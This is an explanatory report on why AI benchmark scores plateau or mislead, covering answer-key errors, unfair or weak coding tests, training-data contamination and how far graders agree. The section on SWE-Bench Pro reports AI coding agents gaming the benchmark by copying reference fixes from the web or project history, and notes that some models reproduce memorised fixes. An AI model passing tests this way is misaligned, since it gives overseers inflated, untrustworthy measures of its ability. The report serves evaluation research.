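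The top models still seem to be stuck at about a third on the original CritPt. The best score on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard is 35.7%, from Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5.6-Sol is about three points behind, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only 70 problems. But GPT-5.6-Sol had already scored 87.5% on the corrected problems, so this leaderboard alone is not good evidence that frontier models have reached their limit in research-level physics.

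The corrected problems also separate models better. Kimi K3, an open model, was 9 points behind GPT-5.6-Sol on the original CritPt and 21 points behind on the corrected version. The formula for observed scores predicts this compression of the gap on the original.

PHYBench shows that a bad grader can also change the order of models. GPT-5.6-Sol was 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro before the audit, but the two were level at about 90% afterward. The grader had apparently rejected far more correct answers from GPT-5.6-Sol than from Gemini, perhaps because GPT-5.6-Sol tended to write its formulas in a different form from the reference answers. As with Fiedler's judge, applying the same correction to both models would have left GPT-5.6-Sol behind.

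CritPt's makers have since released a revised dataset, CritPt v2. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now uses 40 hard problems from CritPt v2 in its composite index, along with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 HLE questions that the company describes as a refined and updated version of the exam.

### The questions that GPT-5.6-Sol still missed

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on each of 45 questions. These are about 10% of the 462 questions left in the six benchmarks, and 19 of the 45 are from HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues examined the 45 questions and described several recurring mistakes.

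The model sometimes answered a slightly different question from the one asked. One HLE problem was to add three symmetry factors, which physicists use to avoid counting the same particle process twice. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the right factors (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals, which gave about 0.09 instead of 192. In a PHYBench question about light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength that the question explicitly excluded.

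The model also overlooked special cases. In all four attempts at a CMT-Benchmark question, it accepted a claim that a certain system is superconducting. The question allows for the possibility that electrons can't move from one site to the next, in which case the claim is false. On a CritPt problem about how particles respond to light, the model left out the complex phase of some parameters, and in one attempt it explicitly assumed they were real. This removed terms that can change the sign of the answer.

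In other cases the model used a correct result where it didn't apply. On an HLE question about a projectile that explodes in flight, GPT-5.6-Sol reasoned about the fragments' centre of mass as if they all landed at the same moment, although they can land at different times. On another HLE question, three of its attempts took a minus sign from a published calculation of a related but different quantity.

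These are real limits of the model, but many of them look like failures to check an answer against the question rather than gaps in its knowledge of physics. GPT-5.6-Sol also solved many questions on some attempts but not others, since its mean@4 on the corrected HLE-Physics is 78.7% and its pass@4 is 91.4%. A model that checked its work more reliably could gain several points without learning new physics.

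High scores on the corrected questions did not carry over to research. The Yale team also tried AI agents based on GPT models on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded on open problems in mathematics, but the agents solved none of them. GPT-5.6-Sol already scores close to 90% on every corrected benchmark except HLE-Physics, so these benchmarks leave little room to measure further progress towards that kind of work.

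### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by a team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, to check and repair all 2,500 questions in HLE. In the first of two stages, outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several AI models tried each question eight times. In-house experts then compared the results and accepted 668 questions without changes.

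In the second stage, two groups of experts independently proposed repairs to the defective questions. AI models suggested further repairs, and in-house experts made the final choice. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The team marked the other 689 as uncertain, because settling them would have required expertise it lacked, an outside authority, or an assumption that not everyone shares.

Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders ignore, so the count overstates how many questions had led graders to mark right answers wrong. Models typically gained about a quarter as much on the full set as on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. This suggests that such changes affected roughly a quarter of the questions in the comparison, which excluded questions with images.

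Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 percentage points on the full set, and 30 to 40 points on the questions with a faulty statement or answer. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full set and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the faulty questions.

Most of the flawed reference answers were simply incorrect. For example, one medical question described a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The reference answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem, and the experts changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve originates.

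Other corrections involve more judgement. One question is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller model propose words that the larger one accepts or rejects. The task is to say what share of proposals will be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two roles. The revised answer is exactly 100%, as the theory predicts. Zhai and colleagues think the original answer confuses theory with engineering, but an engineer who has run such a system might defend it. A model that gave the practical answer would be marked right under the original key and wrong under the revised one.

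The scores on the repaired questions also raise doubts about the new reference answers. Seven models scored between 43% and 52% on these questions, although their scores on the full verified set ranged from 29% to 48%. The weakest, Grok 4.1 Fast, rose from 8% to 43% on the repaired questions and came close to much stronger models. One possible reason is that AI models helped with the repairs. If the experts leaned towards answers that several models gave, the new reference answers would favour responses typical of models. Zhai and colleagues used the models' output only as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The higher scores could also arise without any such bias if the full set still includes the uncertain questions, because wrong keys among them would lower every model's score there.

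The repairs also made models look better at judging their own answers. In HLE, a model states how confident it is in each answer, and the calibration error measures how far its confidence is from its success rate. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. A model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong, so it makes sense to start an audit with high-confidence answers that were marked wrong. Ambiguous questions can instead lower a model's confidence. When experts repaired faulty question statements, the models' average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points.

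The number of defects an audit finds also depends on how the auditors handle uncertain cases. Among the physics questions that failed the first stage of HLE-Verified, experts judged only 30% of the problem statements valid and called most of the others uncertain. The Yale reviewers assigned a definite cause to each of the 98 HLE-Physics rejections and attributed 86 of them to the benchmark. Their physics expertise probably helped, but their three labels also did not include "uncertain".

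Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper and faster models, scored 54.9% on HLE-Verified in September 2026, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. The best score in Zhai and colleagues' tests was 48.2%, from Gemini 3 Pro. Scores on HLE-Verified are therefore still rising, but it is unclear how much further they can go. Google doesn't specify in the announcement whether the 54.9% includes the 689 uncertain questions, which make up 28% of the exam. Nobody knows how many of those questions have a reference answer that a fully capable model would match.

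## Audits of coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks grade a model's work by running it, because programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, while a physics question usually has one answer that a grader can look up. SWE-bench, the best-known family of such benchmarks, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss their code. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, that a project's programmers have already resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

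The grader is a set of tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass and should still pass afterwards, which catches patches that break something else. The model earns the point only if every test passes, so a patch that fails one test in fifty scores zero.

The project's programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix. Tests that depend on an incidental detail of that fix cause false rejections, and tests that cover only part of the change cause false acceptances.

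### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an early attempt to remove unfair tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. By February 2026, the rise in scores had slowed, with the best at 80.9%, and OpenAI re-examined the tasks that models kept failing.

The new audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any defect they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests rejected working solutions that didn't match details of the original fix. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

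One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams of program structure to show the types declared for variables. In their fix, pylint's programmers added a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, but the hidden test file starts by importing the function. If a model puts the same logic in a function with another name, the file fails to load, and the model fails before any diagram is tested.

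The other main defect is tests that check for fixes the task description doesn't mention. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original change fixed three problems in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that problem and failed the tests for the other two.

The audit seems to explain the plateau almost fully. About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are defective. If no model could pass them and the other tasks were sound, the ceiling would be about 84%, just above the best score at the time.

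However, GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If those tasks were among the 82, and the model that scored 80.9% also solved 31 of the 82, it would have passed about 374 of the other 418 tasks and failed about 44 that had no known defect. On that assumption, the top models in February still had many ordinary tasks left to solve, and their plateau was partly real.

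Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set a new best score of 93.9% (according to the reference page *SWE-bench*), well above the supposed ceiling. Even if it solved every task without a known defect, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 defective ones. On the same assumption as before, at least 4 of the 13 points it gained over the previous best came from defective tasks. Some of the improvement was probably real, since Mythos Preview also beat its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, by 24 points on the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

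OpenAI may also have counted as defective some tasks that a strong model can pass fairly, because its criterion included extremely difficult tasks as well as impossible ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a lower error rate of 5 to 10%, which would put the ceiling at 90 to 95%. Epoch AI also found that the setup had been holding scores down. In February 2026, it upgraded the software around the models and changed the limits on how much text they could process, and the re-tested models scored significantly higher.

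### How contamination hides a ceiling

One of the 31 nearly impossible tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests depend on a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 identified `edit_only` as an option Django had added around version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The change was evidently in the model's training data.

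Contamination of this kind can hide a ceiling. If 16% of the tasks have unfair tests, models that have never seen the fixes should level off near 84%, and someone would probably investigate. Models that have memorized some of the fixes continue past 84%, and the curve doesn't show where memorization starts to raise their scores. The lack of a plateau then looks like evidence that the benchmark is sound.

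OpenAI tested how widespread the exposure was by having GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the original fix and the tests, and it could use up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details that they could only have learned in training. Given only the ID of a task about usernames, Gemini produced the corrected pattern and the line numbers where it belonged.

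This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. A model that could recite a task's fix when prompted might still solve the task without using that memory. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training. That is plausible for the tasks with unfair tests, but OpenAI didn't estimate the effect on the whole score.

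Older benchmarks give some idea of how large the effect of memorization could be. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two sets of short programming exercises. Models did better on the exercises that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32 to 62.5%. Common exercises may also be easier, so memorization may not account for the whole gap.

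### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had built the benchmark and added written requirements to each issue so that models would know what the tests expected. It said that humans had verified all the tasks and that each had enough context to be solvable. When the benchmark launched, the best model, GPT-5, scored 23.3%.

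Eight months later, the best score was 80.3%, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

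The reviewers sorted the defects into four types. Overly strict tests enforce details that the instructions don't specify, and underspecified instructions leave out requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported one such case from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, where the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

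The engineers' judgements overlapped with the types of defect that the agents had flagged in 74% of cases. The engineers tended to find several defects in one task. They differed most from the agents on low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

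### How models scored 80% with 30% of the tasks broken

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but the top score is higher than that. Part of the discrepancy arises because the 30% includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which don't lower the ceiling, since a correct patch still passes them. Without those tasks, the share that could cause false rejections is 23.3% according to the agents and 24.7% according to the engineers. This raises the ceiling to between 75 and 77%, which the top score still exceeds by four or five points.

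A separate audit gives almost the same ceiling. Datacurve, the company behind the competing benchmark DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations on 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had an LLM judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. By the formula for observed scores, a perfect model would score 76%, and a real ten-point improvement would raise the score by less than seven points. The close match is partly luck, because 30 tasks leave a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, and the judge presumably made mistakes too.

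To get from 76% to 80.3%, a model that passes every fair task also has to pass at least 15 to 20% of the tasks with unfair tests or instructions. If it fails some fair tasks, it has to pass more of the unfair ones.

The best-documented way to pass a task without solving it is to look up the answer. The tasks come from public projects, so the original fixes are online, and some test environments also contained the project's later history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an AI agent to read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of them, the model had found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the project's history for the later change. Overall, the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

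Cursor then removed the history, blocked almost all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.8's score fell by much less than the share of fixes it had copied, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without copying. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by less than a point. This suggests that the restrictions alone didn't make the tasks much harder, although a newer model might rely more on legitimate lookups.

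Claude Opus 4.8's restricted score is also slightly below the estimated ceiling of 75 to 77%. Cursor's 14 points can't simply be subtracted from the 80.3% record, because the test runs were different, but an effect of that size is about three times the gap between the record and the estimated ceiling.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark for Scale AI and Reflection AI, and report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, and the loss of the other 114 lowered its score by about 16 points. The paper also describes another team's repair of the benchmark, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

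Memorisation from training is a less certain explanation for results on SWE-Bench Pro than for those on its predecessor. In February, OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But Ganhotra points out that by April OpenAI had attached a note about evidence of memorisation to its own SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5.

Models can also guess what a test requires. A programmer who studies the code around a bug can often tell what name the project would give a new function, and models probably get better at this as they improve. The tasks whose instructions Dan and colleagues repaired give a rough idea of how often guessing or memory succeeds. For 18 of the 27 repaired tasks they examined in detail, every configuration they ran on the old version had failed. At least one had passed each of the other nine despite the faulty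 instructions.

Other tasks were broken only some of the time. In one task from a program called flipt, a correct patch also had to update a file of sample settings. If the model had edited the same lines that the grader needed to change, the grader's change failed and the model failed the task. Two models lost 44 runs to clashes of this kind. In 16 other tasks, a correct patch failed whenever any unrelated test in the same file failed. A model that passes such a task on half its attempts loses only half a point on average, although an auditor would rightly call the task broken.

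### Tests that accept too much

Another flipt task adds a cache, a store of recent results that saves the program from computing them again. The tests check only how the code handles errors. According to Dan and colleagues, a patch passes even if its read function always reports finding nothing in the cache and its write function does nothing.

*SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the patches that a GPT-4-based agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified, where it passed 112 tasks (22.4%). The reviewers judged 14 of the passing patches incorrect and 11 incomplete, and in another 37 cases the issue or the discussion below it already contained the solution. Not counting these 62 passes reduced the score to 10.0%. This correction is strict, because an agent that reads a suggested fix in the issue and applies it has done part of a programmer's job.

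METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review AI patches for 95 tasks. The patches had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Maintainers may reject a patch because it is untidy or hard to maintain, so not every rejection means that the tests accepted a patch falsely. But the rejections do show that a model could get a perfect score on SWE-bench and still write many patches that a project would not use.

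Undeserved passes can offset false rejections, so a model that scores 76% on SWE-Bench Pro might have solved every task that has fair tests, in which case the benchmark is the limit. Or it might have solved fewer and made up the difference with incomplete patches and copied fixes, in which case the model still has a lot of room to improve.

### What happened after the repairs

Dan and colleagues tried to settle the question by repairing the benchmark. Language models compared each task's instructions with its tests and searched failed attempts for signs of a faulty task. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking every defect the models reported, and a final review covered the whole set.

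Under the engineers' repair rules, the instructions had to mention every behaviour that a hidden test checked, but were not allowed to explain how the original programmers had produced it. The engineers never changed a test to match the instructions. After correcting a reported defect, they gave the new instructions to a colleague who had seen neither the old task nor the original fix, and kept the correction only if the colleague's solution passed. If the tests were at fault, they usually removed the task.

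They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, counting each under its main defect:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Rejects correct patches |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Rejects correct patches |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Rejects correct patches |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Accepts incomplete patches |
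| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Makes the task easier |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The total is 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's figure, but most of the difference comes from how the two teams counted. Many of the repairs to the grading software made it run only the relevant tests instead of a project's entire collection, which avoided crashes and delays that affected only some runs. Excluding the tasks with grading software repairs and the miscellaneous cases leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark.

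Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version, with no internet access and every patch graded in a clean copy of the project. It failed four tasks, each of which was solved by at least one other leading system. This result doesn't mean that the models behind the 80.3% record could have scored as high, because Claude Opus 5 is newer, the team had removed 89 tasks, and the model may have memorized some fixes during training.

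The tasks that every configuration had failed are better evidence that the benchmark was at fault. One task is to write a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, it passes the hidden test only if it reports "Sample" for a file called Sample.app. The instructions didn't say to drop the .app ending, and models reported "Sample.app" or an error message. Once the instructions mentioned this, all five systems the team tried solved the task. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18 repaired tasks that no configuration had solved before.

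Scores also plateau on the new version. Claude Opus 5 (99.4%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (99.1%) are statistically tied, most likely because too few tasks are hard enough to separate them. Weaker systems still differ, with scores as low as 87.2%. On a subset of 51 harder tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

Even the repaired benchmark has limits that come from its setup. Each attempt had a 50-minute limit, which Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 78 times. It still passed 65 of those tasks with what it had written by then, but the other 13 make up more than a third of its roughly 33 failures, and it might have passed some of them with more time. The team also tested three open models with three different sets of tools around the model. Scores varied by less than two points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for Inkling.

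### The auditors' own interests

Most of the organisations that audited these benchmarks also compete on them or sell an alternative. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro shortly after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI on that benchmark. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news report whose headline accuses OpenAI of double standards, quotes readers asking whether a company that can't bear to lose just changes the exam.

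The case against SWE-Bench Pro doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI, which did have something to gain. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' history. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, then rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis made that change several weeks before OpenAI published its audit, and for a different reason. Scale AI, which had every interest in defending SWE-Bench Pro as its own benchmark, later helped to repair or remove two thirds of it.

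Datacurve's figures need more caution because they make its own benchmark, DeepSWE, look good. The same audit found that DeepSWE's tests wrongly rejected only 1.1% of correct patches and wrongly accepted 0.3% of incorrect ones. Cursor also has a benchmark to promote, CursorBench, but it has little reason to invent the result Jain reported, that Cursor's own model lost more points than any other on SWE-Bench Pro when it could no longer look up the fixes.

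Outsiders could judge these audits better if they could see the verdict on each task. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings on both benchmarks without those verdicts. He proposes that every leaderboard include a record of what reviewers checked and removed, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. He wants the same for the private benchmarks that developers increasingly report. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one of them, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose the tasks or how they were vetted. If scores on Expert-SWE stop rising, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to check whether the tests are the cause.

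## How far graders agree on open-ended work

A person or an LLM judge has to grade open-ended work such as a legal memo or a marketing plan, usually without an answer key, because a computer can't run it against tests as it can a software patch. To find out how far they can trust the grades, evaluators have two graders mark the same work and measure how often they agree.

### Three measures of agreement

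Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high just because both graders pass nearly everything. In the table below, two equally strict graders mark the same 100 answers and agree on 90.

| Answers | Both accept | Both reject | Graders disagree | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are good | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Most are good | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
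| Nearly all are good | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement the graders would reach if each kept the same acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the bottom row, each grader accepts 95% of answers, so they would agree on 90.5% of answers by chance. The two graders never reject the same answer, so their rejections are useless for finding a strong model's few remaining failures.

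In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort the grading criteria of a medical benchmark into factual, procedural and normative ones. The models agreed 80% of the time, but most of the criteria were normative, so they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, in a version for more than two graders, was only 0.43.

Numeric scores need another measure, because a 7 and an 8 out of 10 are close but count as a disagreement. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work:

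ICC = V_work/(V_work + V_graders + V_noise)

V_graders is the variance from some graders being stricter than others, and V_noise is the remaining variance. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 3, the ICC is 4/8, or 0.5. Averaging the scores of four graders divides the last two variances by four and raises the ICC to 0.8.

The ICC also depends on how much the work varies. If the same graders mark essays that are more alike, with V_work equal to 1, the ICC for a single grader falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the graders are as careful as before. A grader that reliably separated last year's models may therefore fail to separate this year's if they are closer in quality.

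### From agreement to accuracy

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on work tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabeled work by a model and a professional on 220 of these tasks. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, and an automatic grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

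The 71% is not an upper limit for the automatic grader, because the experts' own mistakes lower it. Suppose every comparison has a right verdict, and each expert reaches it independently with probability q. The experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

and solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

If two experts agree 71% of the time (A = 0.71), q is about 0.82. A perfect grader would therefore match one expert about 82% of the time, 11 points more often than a second expert would.

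We can estimate the automatic grader's accuracy, r, in the same way. The grader agrees with an expert at a rate of r·q + (1 − r)(1 − q), and setting this to 66% gives an r of about 75%. The five-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about seven points in accuracy.

These accuracies also limit the win rate a model can score. If expert graders are right 82% of the time whichever side deserves to win, a model that always did better work than the professional would win only 82% of comparisons. With the automatic grader it would win 75%. A real gain of ten points would raise the measured win rate by about 6.5 points with the experts and five with the automatic grader. Patwardhan and colleagues say GDPval's win rate has no upper limit as a measure, because evaluators can replace the professional's work with that of a stronger model. That would give models a harder opponent, but the graders'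 errors would still limit the score against any given opponent.

This kind of noise therefore can't explain a plateau near 50%. The best model in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and a better model could have scored well above that even with the automatic grader.

### When the calculation fails

The 82% figure is approximate, partly because GDPval allows ties and counts half an agreement when one grader calls a tie and another picks a winner. The assumption of independence matters more than this imprecision.

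Comparisons differ in difficulty. Suppose all experts judge 42% of the comparisons correctly and can only guess on the other 58%. They will agree on all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, which again makes 71%. But a perfect grader would now match an expert only 71% of the time, no more often than another expert would. If experts do at least as well as guessing on every comparison, a perfect grader would match an expert between 71% and 82% of the time.

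Experts can also share a mistake. If two consultants both prefer the more attractive slide deck and overlook a wrong total in it, a perfect grader would disagree with both of them. If many comparisons are like this, a perfect grader could match the experts less than 71% of the time and look worse than a mediocre one.

Finally, some comparisons have no right verdict. Two sound marketing plans may differ only in matters of taste, and q then has no meaning. Even so, a grader that always predicted the majority's preference would match individual experts at least as often as the experts match each other.

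Human agreement on a language test can fall far short of the real upper limit. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the same 140 speech samples. Two raters' scores correlated at only 0.39 on average. A single rater's scores correlated at about 0.6 with the average of all 80, but a perfect grader could reach about 0.99 because that average has so little noise.

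An LLM judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other without being a better grader. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, and the average kappa between two of them was 0.53. An LLM judge's kappa with each person was 0.53 to 0.58, but its kappa with the majority label was 0.73, higher than that of any two people. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.59 between an LLM judge and an expert and 0.48 between two experts, and rightly doesn't treat the judge as superior. Noise in both experts' labels lowers their agreement with each other, while a consistent judge adds little noise of its own when compared with an expert.

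A fair comparison also measures people and LLM judges against the same target. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares the judges' scores with the median of three experts, but it can only compare each expert with the median of the other two. The median of three is less noisy and easier to match, which favours the judges.

### Agreement falls as the work improves

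Experts in the GDPval study agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. The experts' accuracy, q, therefore falls as a model approaches the professional's level. It should rise again if the model pulls clearly ahead, which would lift the ceiling above 82%.

OpenAI also asked other experts to re-rate work on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. In 23% of the new ratings, they judged the model's work better. That is about what one would expect from the 71% agreement rate, and the second experts could be wrong too, so it doesn't mean that 23% of the losses were undeserved.

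The automatic grader also agreed with experts less often on the work of strong OpenAI models than on that of other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own answers. The average of 66% therefore doesn't apply equally to every model, and, as with Fiedler's judge, a correction based on it could leave the scores of one company's models too high or too low.

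Numeric scores are also harder to interpret when the answers are alike. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. On a 0-to-5 scale, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the students' average scores and the judges' average scores was 0.853.

Despite this high figure, agreement differed greatly between the benchmarks. The ICC was 0.905 on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, but only 0.517 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Yet the gap between the judges' and students' averages was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, at 8.5% of the scale compared with 10.2% on STS-B. The ICC was probably low on MT-Bench because the scores varied less, so even small errors obscured the differences between answers.

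The judges also agreed poorly with each other on MT-Bench. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.632 for the average of all six judges, which implies about 0.22 for a single judge. A leaderboard that relies on one judge would need a great many such questions to separate two similar models.

Li and colleagues also compared scales and found that people and judges agreed most on the scale from 0 to 5, slightly less from 0 to 100 (0.840), and least from 0 to 10 (0.805). They recommend choosing the scale carefully, but 0 to 5 isn't always best, since 0 to 10 did better on MT-Bench. With 25 items per benchmark, such differences could be due to chance. A firmer result is that the same judge often gave inconsistent scores on different scales when the task was subjective. If evaluators score two models on different scales, they can't safely treat the difference in scores as progress or the lack of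 it.

### Verdicts on single criteria

Graders can still disagree often when a rubric has them judge one criterion at a time, which should make agreement easier. In the grader study for OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests models on health conversations, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a model's response and a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Most cases had only two graders, and because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was therefore a little under 0.4.

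OpenAI found that its model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, which weights the two verdicts equally so that a grader can't score well by always answering "met". *MeditronFO* (2026) reports scores on the same set of cases of 0.672 for the physicians and 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model.

GPT-4.1 and Gemma thus agree with physicians almost equally well, but they can give the same model different scores. *MeditronFO* compared Gemma's grades for gpt-oss-120b with the scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1. Gemma's were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, and 6.4 points lower on the subset that uses criteria several physicians agreed on. Some of this could come from differences between the test runs. But a developer who changed graders from one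 model to the next could create or hide a plateau, even if both graders agreed with physicians equally well.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation, and the choice of criterion explained 4 to 7%, so better rubrics alone would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

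Agreement is higher when the criteria are easier to check. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 human verdicts on whether an AI agent's research report or the record of its coding session meets one criterion. They first removed criteria that were subjective or that nobody could check from the evidence. Two groups of people then labelled all the cases independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. By the formula for q, each group was right about 95% of the time.

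The best LLM judges did about as well as people on balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of met and unmet criteria that a judge identifies correctly. On research reports, people scored 94.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7%. On coding sessions, which were about seven times as long, people scored 90.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%.

These scores probably have their own ceiling. Peng and colleagues produced the final labels by rechecking the cases on which the two groups had disagreed. If both groups made the same mistake, it most likely stayed in the labels, and a judge that gave the right verdict would be marked wrong. We therefore can't tell from comparing people with judges whether the best judges are already more accurate than people.

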